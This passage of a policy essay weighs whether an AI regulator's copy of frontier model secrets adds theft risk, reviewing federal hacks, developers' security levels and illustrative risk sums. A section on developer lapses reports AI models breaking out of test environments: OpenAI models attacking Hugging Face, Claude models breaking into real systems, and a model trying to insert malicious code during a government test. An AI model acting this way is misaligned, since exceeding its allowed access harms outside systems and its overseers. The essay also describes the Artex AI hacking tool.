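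The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those export controls, is part of Commerce. When SIIA objected in 2024 to the Bureau's plan to collect developers' answers by email, intruders had recently broken into email accounts at Commerce.

### What State could see and Commerce could not

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security centre noticed something odd in its mail system. The next day an alert written by its staff, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert relied on a log that records when somebody opens items in a mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence, which State had bought but few, if any, of the other victims had.

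The licence alone would not have been enough. The log is enormous, and the Board heard that few organisations studied it in detail. State had three years' experience of strange access to its mailboxes and had built rules that compared each program's behaviour with its usual pattern. Staff investigated the activity flagged by one of these rules, "Big Yellow Taxi", even though the rule had produced false alarms before and the activity could have been normal.

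| | State | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest access reported | 13 June, as State told the FBI | 6 June, from later logs |
| How it found out | Its own monitoring, 15–16 June | Microsoft told it, 23 June |
| Approximate time to discovery | Two to three days | 17 days |
| Detailed log of earlier mail access | Yes | No |

State's figure may be too low, because State gave the FBI its dates early in the investigation and the intruders had access to some victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks. Even so, both delays were far shorter than Mandiant's median for espionage. Commerce's delay was short partly because State called Microsoft on 16 June, which started Microsoft's investigation. The call also led Microsoft to the other victims, so State's spending on logs protected more than twenty organisations that had not paid for them.

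Commerce still had trouble measuring its loss. Microsoft first told it that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but later records showed that they had first gained access 15 days earlier. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce after the discovery, but it could not supply detailed records for the earlier period because it had never collected them. It shared some other logs, but they were too few for a complete assessment. Then it named Commerce as a victim in a public blog post before warning the department.

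Even if Commerce had bought the better, more expensive log, its security staff might not have read it. In March 2023, three months before the theft, the Commerce Department OIG's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023) reported on a test of the security centre that served the secretary's office. The centre had not set up its tools properly to detect the inspectors' simulated attacks and struggled to respond to them.

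By the time State raised the alarm, the intruders had already entered several of its mailboxes. Only Microsoft could cancel the key they were using, and it did so no earlier than 24 June, eight days after State's call. State found that the intruders had got into six more accounts, apparently during the last few of those days.

### The Review Board's verdict on Microsoft

The Board called the theft "preventable" and said it "should never have occurred". The House Oversight Committee had also called the OPM breach preventable, but the Board had a better case, because it listed defences that would have prevented, limited or revealed the theft and found that at least one of Microsoft's large competitors already used each of them. Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues, so a forged token has no matching record. Providers can also replace keys automatically every month or give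 each customer a separate key, so that one theft exposes less.

The Board learned about the competitors' defences largely by interviewing them, so the comparison may make them look slightly better than they were. Google had also rebuilt its system only after a serious break-in in 2009. Google has since linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that attack and the 2011 theft of RSA's login keys. Microsoft had more than a decade to learn from these two well-known attacks on identity systems, which is why the Board blamed its security culture rather than bad luck.

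Nobody has explained publicly how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after the Board asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft told the Board the errors were "not material". The Board reasonably disagreed, because customers who believed the announcement would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. It was also unclear whether the group had taken other keys.

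In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR, the service behind the SolarWinds operation, had got into some of the company's most sensitive corporate email. Microsoft later added that the intruders had reached some of its source code. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who represented the NSA on the panel, wrote that he had since seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to fix the foundations of its security. He wrote this only a few months after the second intrusion, too soon to tell how well the fixes would work.

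### Companies inherit the same weaknesses

Both operations hit companies as well as agencies, and SolarWinds hit far more companies, which weakens the argument that these break-ins show agencies can't be trusted with secrets. The SolarWinds victims included about 100 companies and nine agencies, and most of those CISA had confirmed by March 2021 were in information technology. Carolyn Maloney, chairwoman of the House Oversight Committee, said in an opening statement that some of the victims had "the best cybersecurity in the world". Bing (2021), in *White House cyber adviser says it will take several months*, reported that the intruders had broken into technology companies partly to reach other victims. The higher count for companies doesn't show that they were less secure, since far more companies than agencies used Orion.

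Several leading AI developers rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and agencies use the same providers. This changes the earlier calculation of the risk from a second copy, which assumed that thefts from the developer and the regulator were independent. Suppose that each year a state has a 10% chance of getting a model through any one cloud provider, a 5% chance through the developer's own mistakes and a 10% chance through the regulator's. With only the developer's copy, the total risk is 14.5%. Adding a regulator's copy in a different provider's cloud raises it to about 31%, but adding one in the same cloud raises it only to about 23%, because the second copy adds no new supplier.

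The numbers are invented, and they assume that a breach of the provider exposes both customers, though a separate key for each customer would help prevent that. They also cover only one developer. If a regulator stored documents from every developer in one cloud, a single breach of that provider could expose them all, including those of developers who had deliberately chosen a different provider. The regulator could avoid this by leaving each developer's files with the provider that developer already used, but it would then have to run several systems.

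### Model documents in a commercial cloud

A regulator that keeps model documents in a commercial cloud would probably start by choosing a provider with a FedRAMP authorisation, but the authorisation alone would not show that the documents were safe. The Board found that federal security requirements did not consistently demand sound handling of signing keys and tokens, which had failed at Microsoft. The Board recommended changes to FedRAMP, including special reviews of a provider after a serious incident.

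The regulator could also encrypt the files itself and keep the keys outside the provider's control. An intruder with a forged access token could then open the storage but not read the files. CISA believed that encryption had similarly protected its chemical-plant data. Staff would lose some of the cloud's search and sharing tools, and the encryption would no longer protect a document once an employee decrypted it and emailed it to a colleague.

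Moving everything back to the agency's own computers is not obviously safer. Orion ran on customers' own networks, and some of those customers had no logs. Cloud providers can also spot intruders that an agency has missed, as Microsoft did at the OCC. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted providers to include the necessary logs at no extra charge, but a regulator would still need analysts who could find an intrusion in them, as State's did.

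Even analysts that good would protect some secrets better than others. State raised the alarm two or three days after the first access it knew of. An intruder can copy a short description of a training method in seconds, so with an alert that late, the regulator would know which developer to warn, but the document would already have been copied. Model weights take longer to copy if the regulator limits how fast data can leave. One terabyte takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

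## Whether government defences have improved since 2015

The OPM breach exposed weak login security and poor logging. The US government has since improved both, though more slowly than its own orders required. State-backed intruders have kept getting in, mostly by methods that better logins and logs do not prevent.

### Login, logging and "zero trust"

In June 2015, soon after OPM announced its breach, the White House gave civilian agencies 30 days to fix known software flaws, reduce the number of administrator accounts and require two-factor login. During this "Cybersecurity Sprint", the share of civilian users required to use two-factor login rose from 42% to 72%. Among administrators and others with wide access, it rose from 33% to nearly 75%.

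Agencies supplied those figures themselves and counted users rather than systems. The White House named the Interior Department, whose data centre held the OPM personnel records that X2 stole, among the agencies that had reached about 95% of their privileged users. In January 2023, Interior's inspector general found that the department did not consistently require two-factor login on 89% of its most valuable systems. His staff also cracked 21% of the department's user passwords. The 95% figure and the inspector general's finding on two-factor login could both be true, because an administrator may need a smart card to log in to the network but only a password to open an old application.

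After SolarWinds, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 gave agencies 180 days to adopt two-factor login and encryption. It also set security rules for software suppliers and created the Cyber Safety Review Board. GAO reported in April 2024 that the agencies leading the work had fully completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight tasks. Many of those tasks were to write guidance, so completing them does not show that other agencies followed it.

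Agencies did much worse at keeping logs. In August 2021, OMB told them to keep most logs for 12 months where staff could search them and for another 18 months in storage. Those 30 months would cover even the 21-month intrusion at the OCC. Agencies had two years to reach the rule's highest tier. GAO found that by the deadline only three of 23 had, and 17 had not reached even the basic tier. Agencies told GAO that they lacked skilled staff and had technical trouble collecting the data.

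Even partial compliance seems to have helped, since the OCC and Treasury could measure their losses much better than OPM could. But two agencies are a small sample, and intruders still had access to both agencies' systems for months.

Another OMB rule, from January 2022, promoted "zero trust", in which an agency checks each request separately and gives a user or machine no special rights merely for being inside the network. This is meant to stop an intruder who gets in from spreading, as X2 did at OPM. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, said around the September 2024 deadline that the 24 largest agencies were all more than 90% of the way to zero trust. That month, intruders began the operation that reached more than 400 Treasury computers. The Treasury case is an imperfect test, because the intruders came through a support tool that Treasury trusted, but it shows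 that a compliance score is a poor guide to how an agency will fare against a particular attack.

### Cuts at CISA and the end of the Review Board

CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In November 2026, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the agency, according to a Nextgov headline. The same month, Trump removed the national cyber director and gave the job temporarily to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

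Particular breaches are hard to blame on the cuts to CISA. The agency was growing when Russian intruders were inside nine agencies, and the largest thefts at OPM, State and the OCC began before 2025. The cuts probably matter more after an intrusion, when agencies need help removing the intruders. Removal took at least six months for some of the SolarWinds victims.

The loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board has had a clearer effect on what the public learns about intrusions. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against telephone and internet providers. The public knows so much about how intruders stole email from the State and Commerce departments because of the Board's report on Microsoft. No comparable account exists for the intrusions at Treasury or the OCC, or for any of the later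 ones.

### The SharePoint flaw at the nuclear security agency

SharePoint is a Microsoft program for sharing documents, which organisations can run on their own servers or use in Microsoft's cloud. On 8 July 2025, Microsoft released fixes for flaws in the self-hosted version, but the fixes were incomplete, and attackers found a way around them. Microsoft blamed the attacks on two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China.

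The Energy Department confirmed that the attacks had affected its systems from 18 July, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It said very few systems were affected and credited its wide use of the cloud version, which did not have the flaw. Bloomberg's source knew of no sensitive or classified information that the intruders had taken. Microsoft's attribution covers the campaign as a whole, so there is no official finding about who entered the department.

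Neglect alone does not explain this, because an agency that installed the July fixes on the day they came out was still exposed. The case also makes it harder to give general advice about using the cloud, since Microsoft's cloud exposed the State Department in 2023 but protected most of the Energy Department in 2025.

The intruders are not known to have reached the department's weapons secrets, which gives some support to the case for military-style protection. Model weights that the department obtained under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have been as safe as those secrets only if they were kept on the same classified networks.

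### The FBI's surveillance system

On 17 February 2026, FBI analysts noticed abnormal activity in the logs of an unclassified system that the bureau uses to manage court-approved surveillance. The system held lists of calls to and from monitored phones and personal details of people under investigation. IBTimes UK reports that the intruders bypassed the bureau's own outer defences by entering through the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider that served the FBI.

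The FBI confirmed that it had "identified and addressed suspicious activities" on its networks. It told Congress in early March and had classified the intrusion as a major incident by 1 April. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in its cyber division, said she knew of no other major-incident finding about the bureau's own networks since at least 2020. The notice to Congress described what the system contained, but the intruders may not have copied all of it.

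Officials had not publicly named a culprit by 2 April. The case for blaming China rested on a resemblance to Salt Typhoon's methods, although IBTimes UK put "Chinese Cyberattack" in its headline. A foreign intelligence service would want to know which of its people the FBI was watching, but some criminals would want the same information about their own people.

### QTFY's eight years of attempts

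Most public accounts of state hacking describe one successful break-in. In August 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force published *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, which is more useful because it also lists failed attempts. The report traces QTFY to a Nanjing company founded in 2018 that has business relationships with units of China's Ministry of State Security. Former members of the Chinese military work for the group.

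QTFY's main tool, QScan, searches the internet for vulnerable systems. On one day in 2024 it processed more than two million tasks. According to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026), the results went into a database that now covers nearly a decade. When a new flaw appears, the group can look up who runs the affected product, which gives those organisations less time to install the fix.

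The official timeline covers only a sample of QTFY's activity, and it does not always state whether an attack succeeded. The three agencies describe attempts on the Department of Energy in May 2018, the Department of Health and Human Services in March 2020 and the Senate in March 2026 as unsuccessful. For other targets, they write only that QTFY "used" an exploit, a method of attacking a particular flaw. Those targets were the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA in August 2019, and three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and the Health Resources and Services Administration in September 2024.

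Other entries are marked "unsuccessful", which suggests that at least some of these attacks worked. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) goes further in its headline, which is wrong about the Senate if the advisory is right. The advisory does not describe QTFY taking anything from a federal body. The only theft in its timeline was in May 2024, when the group stole data from more than 300 organisations, including defence contractors, banks and universities.

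The two rounds of attacks also offer evidence on whether agencies were careless or the attackers were too strong. The 2019 attacks used a flaw in a remote-access product that Pulse Secure had fixed that April, four months earlier, so prompt updating would have prevented the attacks. In 2024 QTFY used zero-days in an Ivanti product. Updating could not have stopped those at first, but Ivanti no longer fully supported the version under attack and was telling customers to replace it.

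A department that keeps a group out once may not do so the next time. The National Institutes of Health and the Health Resources and Services Administration are both part of the health department, which had kept QTFY out in 2020, and the Energy Department had kept it out in 2018. These departments run many separate networks, and QTFY needed a weakness in only one of them.

NSA (2026) recommended familiar precautions, such as installing updates and isolating critical systems from internet-facing devices. The Justice Department disrupted QScan and the network that QTFY used to hide where its traffic came from. Uren counts this as the third such China-linked network the US government has disrupted since December 2023. He doubts the disruption will stop the hacking for long, because a sister network of the first network disrupted has since more than doubled in size.

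### The late-2026 intrusions and Artex

In November 2026, several federal bodies discovered intrusions within about two weeks. One affected a system that searches news, satellite images and commercial data for intelligence, and exposed some unclassified information. The CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency all used the system, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. A security adviser said in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) that an adversary could learn the agencies' priorities and blind spots from what analysts searched for. An adversary could learn the same things about an AI regulator from its test plans, even if they contained nothing a developer regarded as secret.

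Another target was the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to check for wanted people and stolen vehicles. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* that sources dated the attack to Thursday 19 November. The Agriculture Department took some internal applications offline after finding an intrusion the same week.

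Few officials have spoken about these incidents under their own names. Trump said of the FBI hack that "it's not good". ABC News' *FBI's national crime database targeted in hack, Trump says* (2026) cites a law enforcement source who confirmed the hack but did not know who was responsible or how much they had accessed. Clayton said only that the FBI had "an incident" and was dealing with it in the ordinary course. Unnamed people supplied the details about the intelligence system, and a department employee supplied those about Agriculture.

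The attribution to China also comes from unnamed officials, and it has become firmer. On 24 November, investigators did not know who had entered the intelligence system, though early signs pointed to China. By 4 December, officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had done it, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They were less sure about the intrusions into the FBI database and the Agriculture Department. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some officials and experts thought the same kind of hackers were probably responsible for both. Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026) also says all three intrusions appeared to be their work.

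The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reports that Reuters could not verify the *Times* report and received no immediate reply from the White House or the FBI. Its headline describes the CIA and FBI systems as classified, which contradicts the *Times*'s account of the intelligence system.

The early case that China was responsible rested partly on the intruders' suspected use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 for security testing. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone could download Artex and the FBI says both criminals and states use it. The officials' later confidence presumably rests on better evidence, which they have not published.

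Treasury had another incident on 24 November, when its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which receives banks' suspicious activity reports, announced unauthorised access to "a limited subset of its systems". *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence that the intruders reached the databases of bank filings or company ownership. Nobody has publicly tied the intrusion to a state or to Artex.

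### How AI changes speed and cost

Artex has no AI model of its own, so its user connects it to an outside one and describes a goal in words. AI agents then turn the goal into commands, run them and decide what to try next. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) quotes an FBI alert saying that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. X2 took 57 days to get from its first login at OPM to copying the background files. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because privileged access comes before the search for valuable files, but the difference is still very large.

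The faster an intruder works, the sooner defenders must detect it. OPM could have prevented the theft of the background files by finding X2 within eight weeks. The State Department took two or three days to detect its 2023 intrusion, which was excellent by the standards of espionage cases, but an automated intruder could have finished long before then. This strengthens the case for limiting how fast data can leave, because such a limit works without waiting for an analyst.

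AI also makes each attempt cheaper. The FBI found that most attackers using Artex chose inexpensive Chinese models, and that people with little technical skill could attack many targets at once. Amazon's investigators saw groups steal access keys to AI models and use them to search for more keys at the owners' expense.

When attacks become easier to launch, the extra attempts can cancel out better defences. Suppose that each attempt to breach an agency once had a 10% chance of success, and the agency faced ten a year. Its chance of at least one breach in a year was 65%. If its defences improve until each attempt has only a 2% chance, but AI lets attackers make fifty a year, the chance is still 64%. The agency's breach record would hardly show that each attempt had become five times less likely to succeed.

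This invented example treats every attempt as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances. Artex typically tries many exploits for known flaws that the target has not yet fixed. Against an agency that has fixed them all, the fiftieth attempt has about as little chance as the first. So many failed attempts also set off alarms. Joe Lin, whose company Twenty sells offensive hacking services, told Nextgov that users of such tools were "trading off on stealth" and depth. But Amazon executives said in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time to react* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that attackers can still blend in, even though the tools leave recognisable traces.

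On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. It reported a marked rise in these attacks since September and found them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

That is probably right about most attacks, and it is the best argument that a careful regulator could still protect itself. But the attacks that agencies detect are disproportionately the noisy ones. A state that badly wants a frontier model could use AI for the routine work and save a zero-day or a key stolen from a supplier for the critical step. Good practice has also proved hard to achieve; most agencies missed the logging deadline.

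Fixing flaws quickly can cause outages. An FBI official told CyberScoop in September that people now discover flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch more often. Administration officials have linked some of November's federal technology outages to this patching. Agencies may therefore hesitate over an urgent update, though a regulator could more easily keep its test machines off until staff had installed it.

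### The cases compared

The table leaves out the FDIC, the federal courts, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and QTFY's 2019 targets because too little is public about them to fill a row.

| Case | Entry route | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council (Canada), 2014 | Not public | Not public | Canada's signals intelligence agency | More than 40,000 files |
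| OPM (X2), 2014–15 | Contractor's password | 343 days | OPM | Background files on 21.5 million people, and other records |
| Nine US agencies, 2020 | Tampered SolarWinds update | At least 15 months for the whole operation | FireEye | Unclassified email; full extent unknown |
| State, 2023 | Stolen Microsoft key | Two to three days | State | About 60,000 emails |
| Commerce, 2023 | Stolen Microsoft key | 17 days | Microsoft | Email, amount unknown |
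| OCC, 2023–25 | Service account; how intruders took it over is not public | About 21 months | Microsoft | Access to about 150,000 emails |
| CISA, 2024 | Ivanti remote-access product | Three days | CISA | Possible access; no sign of exfiltration |
| Energy laboratories and two health agencies, 2024 | Ivanti zero-days | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Treasury, 2024 | Stolen BeyondTrust key | About 97 days | BeyondTrust | More than 3,000 files opened |
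| Energy, including the nuclear security agency, 2025 | SharePoint flaw | Not public | Not public | A few systems affected; no known sensitive data |
| FBI surveillance system, 2026 | Internet provider's infrastructure | Not public | FBI | Investigation data; amount not public |
| CIA and two other spy agencies, 2026 | Not public; Artex suspected | Not public | The agencies | Some unclassified information |
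| FBI crime database, 2026 | Not public; Artex suspected | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Agriculture, 2026 | Not public; Artex suspected | Not public | Agriculture | Not public |

OPM is the only victim whose intruder is known to have logged in with an ordinary user's password. In eight of the later cases, intruders came through a supplier's product, key or network. The cases fit two explanations. Two-factor login may have forced state hackers to find other ways in, which would be a success even though the breaches continued. Or state hackers may always have used several routes, as the theft of RSA's login keys in 2011 suggests.

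Times to discovery have not steadily improved. State and CISA found their intruders within days, but the longest intrusion in the table, at the OCC, ended only in 2025. The agencies themselves discovered three of the 2026 intrusions, and the FBI found its intrusion from logs. That is encouraging, though an intruder who leaves many traces is also easier to find.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

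This table does not show whether agencies usually fail, because it leaves out both undisclosed intrusions and the agencies that kept intruders out. The shorter list of agencies that hold company secrets has the same gaps. The timeline in the QTFY advisory is a rare source of evidence on agencies that kept intruders out, because it names three federal bodies that resisted QTFY on particular dates. Without the advisory, nobody outside government would have known about those attempts.

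Press coverage adds another bias, because reporters are more likely to write about a break-in at the CIA than one at a small licensing office.

Counting known breaches over time does not reliably show whether defences have improved, because better defences can raise the count. Imagine 100 agencies, each with a 4% chance of a serious breach per year, where only a quarter of breaches ever become public. The public hears of about one a year. If reforms halve the risk to 2%, but better logs and stricter reporting rules make three-quarters of breaches public, the public hears of about three every two years, a 50% increase even though the risk has halved.

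Deliberate tests would be more informative. In 2023, CISA's hackers broke into a civilian agency through an unpatched flaw and went unnoticed for about five months. Neither that test nor the fourteen breaches can establish how often defences fail, but CISA could run the same test on a random sample of agencies and publish the share that kept its hackers out, without naming the agencies.

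## Whether AI companies guard their secrets better than agencies do

The record of agency breaches is not a reason to leave frontier model secrets with their developers unless developers guard secrets better than agencies do. There is little public evidence on this, and most of it concerns Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What level 3 means against a leading state

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (SL-3). According to *The Jerusalem Post*, the report cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

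Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, but RAND could have overestimated Anthropic's security or underestimated it, since an outsider can miss weaknesses as easily as defences.

In a Risk Report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer met that standard, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' networks, so its admission about itself is stronger evidence than its claim about them. Another blogger, thezvi, praised the company's openness in *Anthropic Risk Report*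 (2026) but wrote "No good" about its leaving states out of scope.

SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates, not the standard operations of a leading state. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. If the rating is right, a state that devoted just one of them to Anthropic or OpenAI would have a good chance of success. Nobody can put a percentage on that chance, and a few of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker.

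The companies don't seem to have moved far up the scale. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most labs between SL2 and SL3. He worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and called this an informed guess. If he and the newspaper's sources are both roughly right, the two leading developers have risen less than one level in almost three years, while their models have become much more valuable to steal.

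Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolation soon. Rosen thinks isolation and tighter limits on staff access would slow a developer's work on new models. A regulator that only tests models wouldn't have this problem, so it could isolate its machines sooner than developers can.

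### Break-ins and lapses at developers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed serious incidents in the following months, but none of those described here was a theft of weights.

This is only mildly reassuring. Ladish pointed out that most targets on leaked NSA lists never appear in public accounts of hacking, and concluded that victims never detect most state intrusions. But some victims may have detected the intrusions and not disclosed them.

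In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay urging developers to protect their unreleased models better. *The New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

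The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. But researchers routinely discuss their methods in ordinary messages, and RAND's security levels measure how well a company protects its model weights. A company could therefore reach SL4 and still have the techniques used to build its models stolen.

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

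Anthropic's Risk Report describes what is probably the same incident, although the details differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes it to contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

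Nobody took the weights. The intruders could only send requests to the model, and Anthropic could cut off their access, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen a copy. Still, the route was much like the one into OPM, where an intruder used a background-check contractor's credentials. The forum users reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, but a state with the same credentials might have.

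That July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an automated attack on its systems, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm. thezvi reports that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

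These were failures to contain a model, so they are indirect evidence about keeping spies out. Both problems involve unexpected outgoing traffic, which Anthropic missed at the time. That traffic left a contractor's test environment, though, and Anthropic may more closely monitor the network that holds its weights. Aalok Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026), a commentary for the think tank CSIS, argues that the Hugging Face attack exposed deep flaws in both the labs' security practices and the government's oversight of them.

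Moving dangerous tests from companies to a public body evidently doesn't make them safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, had similar trouble that month when it deliberately gave several models internet access with their safeguards off. The models acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, and in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

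### How developers compare with agencies

Anthropic's defences for its model weights look stricter than those of the agencies that state hackers have broken into. Anthropic lists ten controls, including physical security keys for logging in, approval by two people before anyone can use the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* classes one of the ten, which lets machines run only programs on an approved list, as an SL4 measure. By contrast, many of the Interior Department's most valuable systems still did not consistently require two-factor login in 2023. But Anthropic has redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

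Anthropic's record-keeping has had gaps like those at agencies. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrongly applied setting switched off the filters that should have stopped about 50,000 contractors from getting help with biological weapons. It also stopped Anthropic from logging what the filters would have caught. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it later searched all 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. OPM had no such fallback when it tried to work out what it had lost. But The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

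Comparing the number of known incidents would be unfair to agencies. Inspectors general test them and publish the failures, and the law requires agencies to report major incidents to Congress. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's lapses comes from a report in which the company chose what to reveal. OpenAI's list of known security lapses may be shorter partly because it has published much less about them.

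Developers also have a different motive from agencies, because stolen weights are their own property, whereas the secrets an agency loses belong to somebody else. That should make developers more careful, but only up to a point, because they bear little of the harm a thief might do to the public. Ladish thought commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4. He guessed that SL5 could take a third of a company's budget, which would put any firm that paid for it at a disadvantage. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

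A secret held by companies may not be safe even when the government has a strong interest in protecting it. Chinese hackers stole much of the design of the F-35 fighter, starting by breaking into the less secure firms working on it.

I think a leading developer's weights are safer than a file on an ordinary agency network. It is much less clear whether they are safer than they would be on an isolated test machine at a well-run agency.

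### How much risk a regulator's copy adds

Giving a regulator a copy of a model can add risk even if the regulator guards it better than the developer does. Suppose that over some period a state has a 20% chance of stealing the model from its developer and an independent 10% chance of stealing it from the regulator. The chance that both copies stay safe is then 72% (0.8 × 0.9), so the chance of a theft rises from 20% to 28%.

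The table repeats the calculation for other developers and for five regulators, each with a full copy and a 10% chance of losing it. All the numbers are invented.

| Developer's copy only | With one regulator's copy | With five regulators' copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 44% |
| 20% | 28% | 53% |
| 60% | 64% | 76% |

If developers are at SL3, the bottom row may describe a determined attack by a leading state better than the top row does. In the bottom row, a single regulator adds only four percentage points to the risk. This is an awkward defence of government copies because it relies on the developer probably losing the model anyway, and it would weaken if Anthropic met its goals for 2027.

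The number of regulators matters more than the security of any one of them. If the developer has a 20% chance of being breached and five regulators each have a 10% chance, the regulators add 33 percentage points to the overall risk. A single regulator would need a chance above 40% to add as much. Governments could avoid most of this added risk by sharing one regulator's test results instead of each asking for the model.

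The calculation assumes that a state attacks every copy. A state that attacked only the easiest one would succeed 20% of the time with or without the regulator's copy, because the developer's would still be easier to steal. If the regulator's chance of loss were 30%, the state would attack the regulator instead, and the overall chance of loss would rise to 30%. Leading states can run several operations against a target they want badly, so the true figure for the original example probably lies between 20% and 28%.

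### Shared suppliers and partial copies

As the SolarWinds and Microsoft cases suggested, a shared supplier lowers the total risk, and the effect grows with the number of regulators. If the developer's risk is still 20% and each regulator's is still 10%, but each figure includes a 6% chance of a breach at a cloud company they all use, the total risk with one regulator is about 23% instead of 28%. With five regulators, it is about 36% instead of 53%.

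The calculation changes if the regulator holds only part of the developer's secrets, because losing a document is not as bad as losing a model. Suppose the theft of a model counts as a loss of 100 and the theft of a file about its training counts as a loss of 10. The expected loss is 20 when only the developer's copy is at risk. It rises to 20.8 if the regulator also holds the file, and to 28 if the regulator holds a full copy of the model.

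The theft of a file about the developer's defences could do more damage than the file's own value suggests. Suppose stealing it from the regulator doubles the intruder's chance of stealing the model from the developer, from 20% to 40%. The expected loss becomes 22.6, and most of the increase comes from the second break-in. OPM's stolen manuals may have helped an intruder in this way. A regulator that asked only for paperwork would still need to protect some of that paperwork almost as carefully as model weights.

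### Secrets from every developer in one place

So far the sums have followed one model, which favours the regulator, because a regulator might hold weights from every developer.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of losing their model. A regulator could keep copies of all five models in one store with a 10% chance of a breach, or in five separate stores with a 10% chance each.

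| | No regulator | One store | Five separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of models stolen | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 67% | 71% | 81% |
| Chance of losing all five | 0.03% | 10% | 0.2% |

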